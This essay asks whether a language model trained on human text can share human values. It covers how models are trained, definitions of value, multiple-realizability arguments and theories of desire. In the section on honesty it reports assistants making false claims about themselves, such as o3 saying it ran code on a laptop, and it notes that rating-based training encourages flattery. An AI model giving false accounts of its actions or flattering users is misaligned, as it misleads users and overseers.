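# Does the substrate matter for whether a system trained on human data shares human values?

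## What do "substrate", "values" and "sharing" mean in this question?

Large language models are computer programs that read and write text, and they power assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They learned most of what they can do from books, web pages and conversations that people wrote. People express their values throughout that material when they praise honesty, argue about fairness and criticize cruelty. Whether a system that learns from it comes to share those values is an open question. People who doubt this usually do so because the system is so unlike a person. Philosophers of mind use the word "substrate" for whatever a mind runs on, which for a human is a living brain in a body and for a language model would be a program on computer chips.

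Researchers disagree about what sort of thing an AI assistant is. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe three views: it is a shallow program that matches patterns, an alien creature with goals people cannot fathom, or something like a digital human. They concede that the third view seems the least plausible at first, since neural networks differ greatly from brains and their training differs greatly from human learning. But they also report, from their work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, that assistants behave in startlingly human ways. Whether this likeness extends to values depends a good deal on what "values" and "sharing" mean.

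### How a language model learns

A language model is an artificial neural network, which is a very large number of simple computing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is an adjustable number called a weight. Training changes the weights in two stages.

In pretraining, the network learns to predict text. Dolma, a training collection that has been published in full, contains three trillion tokens, most of them from an archive of the public web (Barolo, 2026, *From Tokens To Agents*). A token is a word or a piece of a word. The network receives the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then computes a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that did come next. The penalty is close to zero when the network was nearly sure of the right token and grows without limit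 as *p* approaches zero. A procedure called gradient descent then changes each weight slightly in the direction that would have lowered the penalty. Repeating this over trillions of tokens produces the model.

This procedure makes no explicit reference to values, but predicting text well requires some understanding of people. Marks and colleagues give the example of a story where Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. A plausible continuation has to fit what each of them wants and what David owes her as a friend. A model needs the same kind of understanding to continue a swindler's letter, and a pretrained model will continue any kind of text. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) points out that such a model tends to reproduce the harmful and biased speech in its training data.

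Post-training turns this predictor into an assistant. Developers first train it on sample dialogues in which the assistant replies well. InstructGPT, an early system of this kind, learned from roughly 13,000 samples that people had written. The next stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Human raters compare several replies to the same request, and a second network learns to predict which replies they prefer. Further training then adjusts the language model's weights to make it more likely to produce replies that the second network scores highly. Barolo notes that some developers now use AI raters, or skip the second network and train on the comparisons directly.

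Marks and colleagues think that a pretrained network can produce many characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They are unsure how complete this account is. If it is roughly right, "the system's values" could mean the values of the character or those of the network that generates it. Marks and colleagues consider it sensible to ascribe values to the character but risky to ascribe them to the network.

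### What it means to represent something

When a person sees a dog, some neurons fire more and others less, in a different pattern than when the person sees a chair. Such a pattern of activity, in neurons or in a network's units, is a representation of the item that evokes it. In a language model, the patterns are lists of numbers, one for each token at each layer. Barolo gives the example of the word "bank", which enters the network as the same list of numbers in every sentence. By the last layers, a river bank and a bank that holds money have quite different lists, because each list has incorporated information from the surrounding words.

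Researchers look for values in the same way. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) took replies that honour a given value and replies that go against it, averaged the network's activity for each set, and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction in the activity associated with that value, such as honesty. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work that recovered moral categories from the middle layers of models with a simple linear readout. Such a readout shows that the information is present, but not that the system's behaviour depends on it. The same paper cites evidence of "moral hypocrisy", gaps between a model's stated abstract principles and its judgments of particular cases.

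### Four differences of substrate, and one of data

People who talk about substrate may mean any of four differences between a person and a model. The data that each learns from is a fifth difference, and an unusual one, because some of it is shared.

| | Person | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Living cells | Computer chips |
| Architecture | A brain in which signals loop back | A stack of layers that signals climb once per token |
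| Learning process | Local changes at synapses, driven in part by innate rewards | Changes across all the weights, driven by prediction and then by ratings |
| Body and drives | Hunger, pain, pleasure in company | None |
| Data | Sights, sounds, touch, company, speech and text | Mostly text |

"Substrate" most readily suggests material, which is the hardest difference to study by itself because nobody has a human brain made of chips to compare with one made of cells. Functionalists hold that a mental state is whatever fills a certain role between inputs, other states and behaviour, so they expect material alone to make no difference. Material does affect energy use. *Conversational Agents and the Understanding of Human Language* (2026) puts the energy for training a large model in gigawatt-hours, against less than one kilowatt-hour a day for a brain.

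Architecture means how a system's parts are connected. Current language models are nearly all transformers, which Barolo describes as stacks of a dozen to more than a hundred layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates each token's numbers by mixing in a weighted share of earlier tokens' numbers. The brain is recurrent, meaning that its regions send signals back to the regions they receive them from, so activity circulates. A transformer loops only in that each token it produces becomes part of its next input.

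*Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* (2025) notes that backpropagation, the calculation behind gradient descent, has no clear counterpart in biology. According to *The Other Mind* (2025), brains learn through local changes at synapses, the junctions between neurons, with the goal of surviving in a complex world, whereas training updates the weights of a whole network to lower a penalty. An infant also starts out with innate drives, which are sources of reward and aversion that it does not have to learn. The nearest equivalent for a model is perhaps the score that people or other models give it in post-training. Drives and body belong together because most drives serve a body. A language model never gets hungry, for example, so what it can write about hunger comes from people who have been hungry.

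Children and language models both learn from human data, but in very different amounts. According to *Conversational Agents and the Understanding of Human Language*, young children hear at most a few thousand words a day. At 5,000 words a day, a child would hear about 18 million in ten years, and the Dolma training corpus is more than a hundred thousand times as large. Text also leaves out most of what a child learns from, such as tone of voice or the look on his sister's face when he takes her toy. And a model in pretraining can't act and see what happens next, as a child can.

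### What a value is

Much of the psychology of values builds on a definition from Milton Rokeach's 1973 book, reproduced in the *Values* entry of the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society. Rokeach defines a value as "an enduring belief" that one way of behaving, or one state of life, is preferable to its opposite. In *Psychology and Value*, Steinert (2023) gives courage and politeness as examples of ways of behaving, and self-respect as an example of a state of life. Steinert also notes that the definition ties values to the justification of judgments and conduct. Liu and colleagues shorten the definition to a standard that guides action, and they adopt Rokeach's remark that such standards show most clearly when they are challenged.

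They also state the idea formally. For a situation *d* and two possible actions, *A* = {*a*₁, *a*₂}, a value *V* is a rule that picks one of the actions, *V*(*d*, *A*), and it does so in every situation. Two values conflict when they pick different actions, *V*₁(*d*, *A*) ≠ *V*₂(*d*, *A*), and an agent's choices across many conflicts show which value it puts first. This definition covers what a value recommends but not why an agent follows the recommendation.

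A value is broader and more lasting than a preference. Someone can prefer tea to coffee this morning, or one reply to another on a rater's screen, without holding any standard that other people could fail to meet. The difference matters because post-training uses raters' comparisons between replies. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that 79% neither define nor describe values and 82% use preferences as a proxy for them. Comparisons can be evidence of a rater's values, but a rater may also favour a reply because it is agreeable, and Barolo notes that training on ratings encourages flattery.

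An instruction also differs from a value because it comes from someone else and lapses when that person withdraws it. A salesman who tells customers the truth only because the manual requires it will stop when the manual drops that requirement, but one who values honesty will object to the change.

Schwartz (2022), whose theory of values is the most widely used in psychology today, describes values as beliefs "linked inextricably to affect". If feeling is part of the definition, a system without feelings has no values however it behaves, and the question is settled before any evidence is considered. Rokeach's definition leaves open whether values require feeling, which is a good reason to start from it.

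### Whose values

Rokeach thought that all humans have the same 36 values but rank them differently, so two people can both believe in honesty while one gives it far more weight. Schwartz arranges ten broad values in a circle, where neighbours such as hedonism and stimulation support each other and opposites such as power and universalism conflict. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) describes the scheme as validated across 82 countries. Oyserman (2015), in *Values, Psychology of*, is more cautious. She describes data mostly from teachers and college students in 20 mainly Western countries, and says China did not fit the expected pattern. She adds that two societies can both prize achievement but disagree about what is worth achieving. Steinert cites research in which values varied more among individuals within a society than between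 societies.

A machine's values should therefore be compared with the range found among humans. A model that ranks honesty above kindness is within that range, even though some people would disagree with it. A model that valued neither would be outside it. The human average is a worse standard, since a model could match it on every value and resemble nobody. In any case, post-training draws on the preferences of particular people. Smart and colleagues found that 91% of the papers they reviewed do not specify whose values they mean. They quote the InstructGPT paper as a candid exception, which describes its model as aligned mostly to the preferences of its own labelers and researchers.

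### Knowing a value, acting on it, caring about it

An agent can share a value to three degrees. It knows the value if it has a concept of it and can use that concept to sort cases roughly as people do. It acts on the value if it chooses as someone who held the value would, including in new situations. It cares about the value if it is motivated by the value for its own sake, and would continue to choose accordingly if the reward or instruction behind the value disappeared.

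A shopkeeper who values honesty can tell a lie from a mistake and a tactful silence from a misleading one. When a customer overpays and leaves, she runs after him, though nobody else noticed. She will sometimes lapse even though she cares about honesty. Oyserman reports that even a value people personally endorse does not influence their actions when it is not salient to them at the time.

A fraudster may understand honesty better than an honest person does, since he makes his living by predicting what people will accept as honest. For months he may behave just as an honest person would, repaying small debts so that he can borrow a large sum. He knows the value but does not care about it, so he acts on it only until lying serves him better.

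The chatbot is a less clear case. It gives an answer most people would accept when asked whether a literally true but misleading advertisement is honest. It also tells the truth much of the time, after training that rewards accurate replies. Yet Marks and colleagues collect cases in which assistants say plainly false things about themselves. OpenAI's o3 model claimed to have run code on its own laptop. A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. These do not look like a fraudster's lies, since there was nothing obvious to gain, but an honest person would not have said them either. Marks and colleagues suggest that the network was drawing on the human characters in its training text.

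It is harder to establish whether the chatbot cares about honesty. Taking the reward away is too weak a test, because a finished model keeps giving truthful replies without further reward, much as a habit continues after its cause is gone. The fact that its honesty began with ratings doesn't settle the question either, since children learn honesty partly through praise and scolding. A better test would put honesty in conflict with an instruction or another goal and look for signs that the chatbot made its choice for the sake of honesty.

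Other researchers draw similar distinctions using different terms. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) adopts Haas and colleagues' distinction between moral performance, which is acceptable output, and moral competence, which is the capacity to produce it for the right reasons. The distinction comes with a warning that a model may copy the form of moral reasoning without any stable commitments underneath. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) holds that current models lack moral competence if it requires motivation and concern for others, so the conclusion depends largely on whether it does. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026) separates moral judgment, moral motivation and the carrying out of a decision. Its term "moral motivation" can mislead, because it refers to consistency between the principles a model states and its outputs, rather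 than to caring about those principles. A high score would be evidence that a model acts on a value, but a model could earn one without caring about that value.

### Several questions in place of one

The answer to "Does the substrate matter?" can depend on which difference and which grade of sharing is meant. Perhaps the difference between chips and cells doesn't matter, and text is enough for knowing what honesty is, but caring about honesty requires drives that text does not supply. Or the right kind of post-training might supply what is missing. An argument that a silicon system can understand fairness does not show that it will treat anyone fairly, and a chatbot's bad behavior does not prove that silicon is the cause.

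Comparing a person with a chatbot works well for some of these questions and poorly for others. *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* (2025) found partial similarities between brain responses and language models, although the two differ in architecture, senses, learning objective and training. These similarities are informative because none of those differences was enough to prevent them. When a person and a chatbot don't match, the result is much harder to interpret, since any of the differences could be the cause. To find out which one is, researchers have to hold most of them fixed, for example by training two networks of different design on the same text, or by comparing one network before and after post-training.

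## Can the same value exist in different physical materials?

Philosophers have mostly used arguments to study the effect of material, because there is no silicon brain to examine. They began with pain, but the argument also applies to values such as honesty and fairness, with a few changes.

### Putnam's argument about pain

In the 1950s some philosophers proposed that sensations are brain processes. In *Multiple Realizability*, Polger (2024) compares this to the relation between water and H₂O. All water is H₂O, and nothing else is. On this view, each kind of mental state matches exactly one kind of brain state.

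Putnam (1975) explained how much the proposal requires in *The nature of mental states*, first published in 1967. If pain is a certain physical and chemical state of the brain, that state must be possible in every creature that can feel pain, including mammals, reptiles and octopuses, and impossible in any creature that can't. The theory requires the same of hunger and every other mental state, so a single counterexample would refute it, and Putnam thought it "overwhelmingly probable" that one exists. He granted that evolution sometimes arrives at nearly the same structure twice, as with the eyes of octopuses and mammals, but he called it an ambitious hypothesis that this would always happen with pain.

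The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* entry puts the argument in a standard form, which comes to this:

1. At least some kinds of mental state can occur in systems of different physical kinds.
2. If a kind of mental state can occur in systems of different physical kinds, it is not identical to any one physical kind.
3. So at least some kinds of mental state are not identical to any one physical kind.

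Premise 1 is the thesis of multiple realizability. The animals Putnam cites to support it all have living nervous systems. The debate also includes robots and Martians because the identity theorists claimed to state a law of nature, and a law has to cover possible creatures as well as actual ones.

Putnam proposed instead that pain is a functional state. He described an organism by a table that gives, for every combination of internal state and sensory input, the probabilities of the next state and of each action. The table does not include what the organism is made of. A physical system realizes the table if its states follow one another with those probabilities, much as a wooden tabletop realizes a rectangle (an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability*). Putnam thought a creature that feels pain must have a table with something like a "preference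 function", which ranks outcomes, and some ability to learn from experience. It must also have sensors that normally signal damage, and those signals must rank very low on the preference function.

Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, extended the argument beyond psychology. Gresham's law, which holds that bad money drives out good, is a generalization about payments. People have paid with wampum, dollar bills and checks. Each payment is a physical event, but a physical description covering them all would be a long list of things with nothing interesting in common. Economists can state the law anyway, because it concerns what money does. Fodor expected the same of psychology. He thought it increasingly likely that automata could fit psychological descriptions without fitting any neurological ones. He also thought that if one such automaton was possible, a great many were, since equivalent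 machines "can be made out of practically anything".

### Fairness as a role

Unlike pain, which comes and goes, a value is a lasting feature of how someone chooses, so it fits most naturally into the preference function in Putnam's scheme. A very simple model would score each option for fairness, kindness and profitability, multiply each score by a weight, and add up the results. In this model, valuing fairness would mean having a substantial positive weight on the fairness score.

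The full role is richer. Consider a manager who has a bonus to divide among her staff. If she values fairness, learning that two people did the same work makes her inclined to pay them the same. She looks for a relevant difference before she pays them differently. She objects when her own boss favours a friend, she gives up something to put it right, and she does so when nobody would have noticed. Each of these is a link between a state of hers and its causes or effects, and none of them mentions neurons. The argument for values then runs:

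1. To value fairness is to have a state that fills a certain role.
2. Systems made of different materials can have states that fill that role.
3. So systems made of different materials can value fairness.

Premise 1 is functionalism about values. Putnam argued for functionalism from the variety of animals, but here functionalism is a premise and the conclusion is about machines. Citing fair-minded machines as evidence for functionalism would therefore be circular.

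How demanding the functional role is depends on whether sharing the value of fairness means knowing what fairness is, acting on it or caring about it. The test for caring is whether the state would persist without the reward or instruction behind it. Even this test concerns causes and effects, so a functionalist can accept all three levels of sharing. People who think caring includes a feeling will say that the functional role leaves the feeling out.

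### Does one role make one kind?

In *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, Kim (1992) accepted that many different physical states might realize pain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he reasoned that sciences group things by their causal powers (what they can bring about), and that a particular pain has exactly the causal powers of the physical state that realizes it. If those states have different powers in people and octopuses, then human pain and octopus pain are different kinds of thing under one name. Kim recommended studying each separately. Applied to values, his argument would make human fairness and machine fairness different kinds of thing.

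McClamrock rejects Kim's conclusion in *Emergence Unscathed*, and Fodor's example of money suggests a reason to do so. Wampum and checks have similar causal powers in a shop, though very different ones when dropped in water. Similarly, physicists still use the concept of temperature even though it takes different physical forms. In a gas it is the average kinetic energy of the molecules, in a solid it is something slightly different, and a vacuum can have a temperature without any molecules.

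Kim's worry still leaves a practical problem, which Colin Klein illustrated with brittleness. Steel and glass can both be brittle, but most of what materials scientists learn about brittle steel doesn't apply to brittle glass. Values could be like this. An employer who has seen someone be honest about small sums will usually expect honesty about larger ones, and experience with people supports that guess. A machine might have a state that plays the role of honesty in every case anyone has tried, without that pattern holding. Calling the state "honesty" would then be correct, but would support fewer predictions than the word does for people.

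William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale raised a different objection in 1999. They noticed that philosophers tend to describe minds in less detail than brains. Philosophers count human and octopus pain as the same because both make the animal withdraw and protect itself, but they count the brains as different because of details of anatomy. If one describes both in equal detail, either the brains look alike too or the pains also differ, depending on how much detail one uses. Bechtel and Mundale added that neuroscientists learn about human vision by studying monkeys, which would be strange if brains did similar jobs in very different ways.

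Carrie Figdor replied that neuroscientists call it "degeneracy" when different structures do the same job. Brain scans sometimes show different areas active in two people doing the same task, or in one person on two occasions. So multiple realization may occur even within a species, although these variations are small compared with the difference between a brain and a chip.

The point about grain is still a good one, and anyone who says that a machine shares a value should state how finely they are describing it. No two people share fairness at a fine enough grain, since they differ in what they notice and how quickly they object, while any program that prints "that's unfair" in the right places would qualify at a very coarse one. A sensible grain lies between these and depends partly on the purpose of the comparison. If the concern is how a system will treat people, the description should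 include its choices under pressure and can probably ignore timing differences of a few milliseconds.

Lawrence Shapiro questioned what makes two realizations of the same kind of thing different. He argued that a steel corkscrew and an aluminium one are not different realizations of a corkscrew, because the properties that let them pull corks are the same. If two devices do differ in the properties that matter to the job, they probably have so little in common that the only laws true of both are "numbingly dull", such as that all mousetraps can catch mice. Shapiro and Thomas Polger later turned this into a strict test. In *On Multiple Realization* (Blog of the APA, 2017), digital and analogue watches pass it because they perform the same function by different mechanisms, and a jeweller would have to repair them differently. Shapiro and Polger think such cases are fairly rare.

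Kenneth Aizawa answered that a difference in one property can compensate for a difference in another, so two systems with different parts can be exactly alike in the respect that matters. But Shapiro's own example may be more important here. If steel and aluminium corkscrews are the same realization, then changing the material makes no difference as long as the relevant properties stay the same. A chip with the properties by which a brain realizes fairness would likewise count as the same realization, and the machine would share the value. Shapiro's objection challenges the claim that very different mechanisms can realize one mental kind, but it does not imply that the mechanism must consist of living cells.

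In *The Puzzling Resilience of Multiple Realization*, Polger and Shapiro also warn against the common argument that minds can run on anything because thinking is computing and any computer can run any program. Scientists can describe digestion as a function from undigested to digested food, but nobody concludes that a stomach is a computer. It takes further evidence to show that a brain weighing fairness against loyalty is doing the kind of computation that doesn't depend on its material.

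### What animals can show

Animals offer the best evidence that different brain structures can support similar mental abilities. Polger gives the example of memory, which depends on the hippocampus in people and on structures called mushroom bodies in bees. More strikingly, crows and ravens do about as well as apes on some tests of planning and tool use, although birds lack the layered neocortex that much of a mammal's thinking depends on.

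These are differences of layout, however. The brains of crows, apes and bees all consist of neurons that signal with electricity and chemicals, and some of the machinery inside the cells is very old. In fruit flies, sea slugs and mice, the same chain of molecules helps to turn short-term memories into lasting ones. Experimenters altered a single protein in the chain and produced animals that can learn something but can't retain it for long. John Bickle takes this as evidence that memory is, after all, realized in only one way at the level of molecules. Aizawa objects that the proteins themselves vary from species to species, but even if he is right, all these animals still use proteins to form lasting memories.

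In one experiment, researchers redirected the nerves from ferrets' eyes to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. The ferrets could see, but much less well than normal ferrets, and the hearing area had developed some of the anatomy of a visual area. Critics of multiple realizability therefore doubt that the rewired brain was doing the same job in a different way.

Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, takes the animal evidence as support for the view that biology matters. He is writing about experience, and notes that attention and the difference between sleep and waking appear in animals both with and without a cortex. These animals share a general kind of nervous activity, in which signals pass from cell to cell while slower electrical rhythms spread across whole regions. In flies, one of these rhythms synchronises with the object the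 fly is attending to, and stimulating a reward circuit can shift it to another object. Bird intelligence is therefore evidence that a mind doesn't require a neocortex, but it leaves open whether cells are necessary.

### Cao on what brains do

Rosa Cao makes the most detailed case that material matters in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (2022). She agrees that function is what counts, but argues that the functions of a brain are so demanding that very few materials could perform them. She does not claim that living tissue has a special ingredient. Many things can catch a mouse because a mousetrap has one simple job, but far fewer things can serve as a part that has to do several connected jobs at once, quickly and in a small space.

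Philosophers have often pictured a neuron as a switch that adds up its inputs and then fires or stays silent. On that picture a chip could easily replace it. Cao draws on several decades of neuroscience to show how much the picture omits:

- **Chemical signals.** Neurons respond to many substances, and not all of these cross from one cell to the next at a synapse. Nitric oxide, for example, diffuses through the surrounding tissue, so its effects depend on where cells lie as well as on how they connect.
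- **Glia.** These are the brain's other cells, which textbooks long treated as support staff. One type, the astrocyte, helps to regulate synapses, and in fruit flies astrocytes directly control some behaviour, including startle responses. Neurons can't survive without glia.
- **Self-modification.** A neuron changes as it works, so its output includes changes to itself that affect how it will respond next time. A replacement with the right responses today would also have to change in the right way by tomorrow.
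- **Metabolism.** ATP, the molecule that carries energy inside cells, also serves as a signal between them. Dopamine plays a part in both blood flow and the control of thought.

Evolution tends to produce this sort of tangle. *Is the mind a program*, an essay on the computer analogy, explains that a new mechanism co-opts existing processes instead of arriving as a separate module. Other processes then come to depend on it. Cao concludes that Putnam's bet looks much worse than it did in 1967. She gives the example of a green brain. Probably no set of materials could together look green and also do everything a brain does, so a green brain probably could not work like ours, even though being pinkish-grey is not one of the brain's functions.

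Cao's doubts concern the whole collection of states that make up an ordinary mental life. She is "agnostic, or even optimistic" about very specific capacities under restricted conditions, since fewer properties matter there, and she cites artificial networks that model parts of vision as relatively successful cases. How far her doubts apply to values depends on whether a value is more like a specific capacity or a whole mental life. Telling fair divisions from unfair ones looks like a specific capacity, but caring about fairness looks much more like a whole mental life, because for a person it involves mood, memory, motivation and attention.

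Even there, Cao may require too much. Two people can both care about fairness although their brains differ in countless details of chemistry and timing, and one person can go on caring when she is tired, medicated or twenty years older. The functional role of caring about fairness must therefore be loose enough to allow for those differences. Mazviita Chirimuuta, whom Cao quotes, compares such patterns to the spiral of a tornado, which keeps its shape while the air in it changes. Cao doubts that there are likely to be patterns of this kind that different materials can realize. Nobody has identified the pattern for fairness, so the dispute remains open. Her paper makes it unsafe to assume that biological details don't matter, but it doesn't show that a value requires everything a brain does.

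### Energy and simulation

*Energy Requirements Undermine Substrate Independence and Mind-Body Functionalism* (Thagard, 2022) reaches a similar conclusion with a shorter argument. Real information processing uses energy, and how much depends on the material. A description of a mind that leaves out the material therefore leaves out energy requirements that any real mind has to meet. Thagard thinks this undermines the use of substrate independence to support several popular claims, including that artificial intelligence is feasible, that robots have moral standing, and that minds could be transferred into computers.

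Energy limits what anyone can build. Cao makes a related point about simulation: computing how two proteins interact for less than a millisecond already takes a great deal of computing power, so simulating a whole brain molecule by molecule may be impossible in any realistic time and space. But these practical limits don't make it impossible in principle. A machine that uses a thousand times as much energy as a judge to decide a case has still decided it. Evolution had to build minds that could run on the energy in food, but a company can build a data centre that uses far more. McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, point out that artificial networks already equal or surpass people on many tasks in language, vision and games, so it is odd to doubt that artificial intelligence is feasible because of the energy it needs. Thagard's argument is stronger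 where a role depends on speed, since a reaction that comes an hour late may no longer be the same reaction.

John Searle's 1980 objection does not depend on how much energy a system uses. He imagined a man in a room who knows no Chinese but follows a rulebook for answering Chinese messages. People outside think the room understands them, but the man understands none of the messages. Searle held that a computer running a program likewise understands nothing. On this view, a program can simulate a mind, but having a mind requires the causal powers of a brain. Poczobut's *Czy świadomość jest niezależna od substratu* quotes Thagard making a similar point, that simulations of ocean waves are not wet.

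*From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* makes the distinction more exact. A system simulates a target if its states map onto the mathematical states of a model of that target. For example, a grid of cells on a screen can simulate a forest fire, with each number standing for a tree, a burning tree or bare ground. A duplicate must also have the same relevant measurable properties as the target and work by the same relevant causal processes. The grid has no heat, so it does not duplicate a fire. Because only the relevant properties and processes must match, a duplicate need not use the original material. The paper counts an artificial heart as a duplicate of a heart, and describes some chips with physical "neurons" and "synapses" as candidates for duplicating neural structures, at least as simple models describe them.

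Searle's point holds for fires and waves, but less clearly for everything. A computer that simulates adding two numbers has added them. Whether valuing is more like burning or adding depends on the level of valuing in question. A program that divides real wages equally has produced an equal division. There is therefore little difference between simulating fairness and being fair at the level of action, provided the program's choices remain fair in new cases. Searle's objection still largely applies at the level of caring, because a system could model what a caring person would do, and act on the model's output, without being moved as that person would be.

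### Replacing neurons one at a time

The best-known argument on the other side relies on a case in which the material changes gradually. Zenon Pylyshyn described such a case in 1980, and David Chalmers developed it to argue that conscious experience would survive the change. The argument is at least as strong for values.

Take the shopkeeper who runs after a customer who has overpaid. Suppose surgeons replace one of her neurons with a chip that responds to every input exactly as the neuron did, then replace a second, then a thousand, and eventually all of them. Since each chip does what its neuron did, her behaviour never changes, including what she would do if nobody were watching or if honesty meant losing the shop. If she stopped valuing honesty at some point, it happened without any change in what she notices, says, chooses or would choose, and it is hard to see what she would have lost.

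Ned Block says the original version of the argument begs the question, because experience might fade while behaviour stays the same, and whether it does is the point in dispute. His objection is weaker against the version about values. Knowing what honesty is and acting on it consist largely in dispositions to judge and choose in certain ways, and the thought experiment is set up so that those dispositions survive. Someone could say that the shopkeeper is no longer honest, despite behaving the same, only if they thought that caring requires experience.

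A more basic objection is that the chips could not do exactly what the neurons did. Godfrey-Smith argues that functional similarity is always a matter of degree. A chip might respond a millisecond late, or fail to change with use as the neuron would have, and these small differences add up over a whole brain. Cao's list of what neurons do includes detecting diffusing gases and exchanging chemicals with their neighbours, which each chip would also have to do. Chalmers answers that neurons are noisy, so a neuron's response always falls somewhere within a range, and a chip whose response falls in the same range does as well as the neuron itself reliably can. Godfrey-Smith replies that this accounts for a single response but not for how differences compound over time.

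Chalmers seems to have the stronger argument in this exchange when it comes to values, at least over short periods. The shopkeeper is still honest after a bad night's sleep, which disturbs her neurons far more than a millisecond's delay would. Over years, compounding differences might well change what she values. But ordinary life also changes people's values, and nobody concludes from this that they never shared the values they began with.

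### Consciousness is a separate question

Much of the literature on substrate is about consciousness, and readers can easily apply its conclusions to values without noticing. Block has pointed out that the only systems we are sure are sentient all process information by turning electrical signals into chemical ones and back. *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* argues that consciousness depends on our being living organisms. Even if both are right about experience, it doesn't follow that a machine can't know what fairness is or act on it.

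Cao explicitly separates the two questions. Her paper is about whether other materials could have the brain's functional organization, and it takes no position on whether the same organization brings the same experience. Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, is more optimistic about machines than Cao, but he also treats the questions separately. He identifies cognitive properties, such as believing that voles are mammals, with certain relations between a brain's inputs and outputs, and he links experience to such relations only by a law of nature. The two questions are connected if caring about something requires feeling, but that claim needs its own defence.

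### From a duplicate to a language model

At the end of the replacement story, the shopkeeper has a brain made of chips and values honesty. She values it because the surgeons copied, neuron by neuron, a brain that already did. If they had copied a fraudster's brain, the chips would have preserved the fraudster's values. Multiple realizability gives no reason to expect good values rather than bad ones, or human values rather than alien ones, since chips that can fill the role of fairness can presumably also fill the role of indifference to it.

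After training, a language model could contain a state that fills the role of fairness, or it could contain something that produces the same sentences in a different way and departs from fairness in situations that the training never covered. The replacement argument can't be used to tell which, because it assumes that the two systems function alike. A language model is not a copy of anyone, so that likeness would have to be established.

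Functionalists also disagree about how much likeness to require. Most hold that a system's internal organization matters as well as its responses. Their standard illustration is Blockhead, a body controlled by an enormous lookup table. In Pelczar's version, a computer finds each pattern of sensory signals in a spreadsheet and sends the muscles the response listed in the next column. The body behaves exactly like a person, but most functionalists deny that it has a mind. Pelczar would say it does, because he thinks any system with the same inputs and outputs as a human brain has the same mental properties. But a brain's inputs come from eyes, skin and ears, and its outputs go to muscles, so a text-only model doesn't meet even his looser standard. Any likeness between the model and a person is partial, and the argument that they share a value works only if that likeness includes what matters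 to the value.

To find out whether that part is present, we have to look inside the network as well as at its replies. McGrath and Russin argue that multiple realizability doesn't justify ignoring a system's physical details. Chess is multiply realizable because people can play it with carved pieces or with coconuts in the sand. Someone who knows the rules can ignore what the pieces look like, but someone working out the rules by watching learns a lot from seeing that the front-row pieces are all the same size and shape, which suggests that they move in the same way. Nobody has written down the rules for fairness in a brain or a language model, so the patterns of activity inside each are part of the evidence about whether they share that value.

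## Does valuing something require a living body or feelings?

Whether a machine can fill the role of valuing honesty depends on what that role includes, and people who agree about whether the material matters can still disagree about this. Some philosophers think a tendency to act in certain ways is enough. Others think valuing involves feelings, and some neuroscientists trace feelings to the processes that keep a body alive.

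Most of the philosophical theories are about desire, which includes both passing and lasting wants. They apply to values because someone who cares about honesty wants people to be honest for its own sake, which philosophers call an intrinsic desire. A desire can be intrinsic even when other motives are mixed in. For example, a father may want his daughter to do well partly because he would otherwise lie awake, but he still has an intrinsic desire if he also wants it for her sake.

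### What wanting requires

A person who wants something tends to pursue it, to enjoy getting it and to learn from what brings it closer. In *Desire*, Schroeder (2006) sorts theories of desire by which of these they treat as its essence and which as a normal consequence.

The most widely held theory defines desire in terms of action. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), one version says that an organism desires something if it is disposed to take whatever actions it believes are likely to bring that thing about. The belief condition excludes tics, such as a stutter. It is harder to exclude Dennis Stampe's case, in which a tennis player who believes that a certain serve will make him double-fault becomes so nervous that he serves that way, though he doesn't want to double-fault.

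This theory is probably the easiest one for a language model to satisfy. An AI agent that tries one repair to a program, sees it fail and tries another behaves as if it wants the program to work. Goldstein and Levinstein reject the objection that a system with only text for input can't understand anything about the world. But they call the data on whether models have the right dispositions to act "not decisive". One difficulty is that an assistant may favour honesty when a question is worded one way but not another, which makes it unclear what the assistant is disposed to do.

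A second theory holds that to want something is to be disposed to feel pleased when it seems to be so and displeased when it doesn't. Galen Strawson supports this by imagining creatures that can't act but still enjoy some events and dislike others, and so seem to have desires. On this theory, a language model would have desires only if it could feel pleasure, and its own reports of pleasure are poor evidence because it learned to write them from people describing theirs. An essay on pleasure and desire at The Brains Blog treats pleasure as a representation that carries information about value and has a particular role in decisions and learning. If that is right, a machine might feel pleasure without a living body. The essay adds that most philosophers explain pleasure in terms of desire, as an experience one wants to continue. They can't then explain desire in terms of pleasure without circularity.

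In his 2004 book *Three Faces of Desire*, Timothy Schroeder instead makes learning essential to desire. He starts from the brain's reward system, which releases dopamine and helps cause both action and pleasure. Rats that have lost this system can still enjoy tastes, so its activity is probably not the same as pleasure. Schroeder argues that the system directly drives a kind of unconscious learning. He concludes that to desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning. On this view, a creature could have desires without being able to move or feel, which many philosophers find hard to accept.

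Post-training uses rewards to change a model, which seems to fit this theory, but the scores usually come from a second network. The representation of a good reply that drives the learning therefore belongs to that network, whereas an animal's reward system is part of the animal. One could count the two networks as a single system, but developers normally detach the second one when training ends, and the assistant's weights then stop changing. On a strict reading of the theory, the assistant would lose its desires before people began to use it. A system that kept learning from rewards it computed for itself would have a much stronger claim to having desires.

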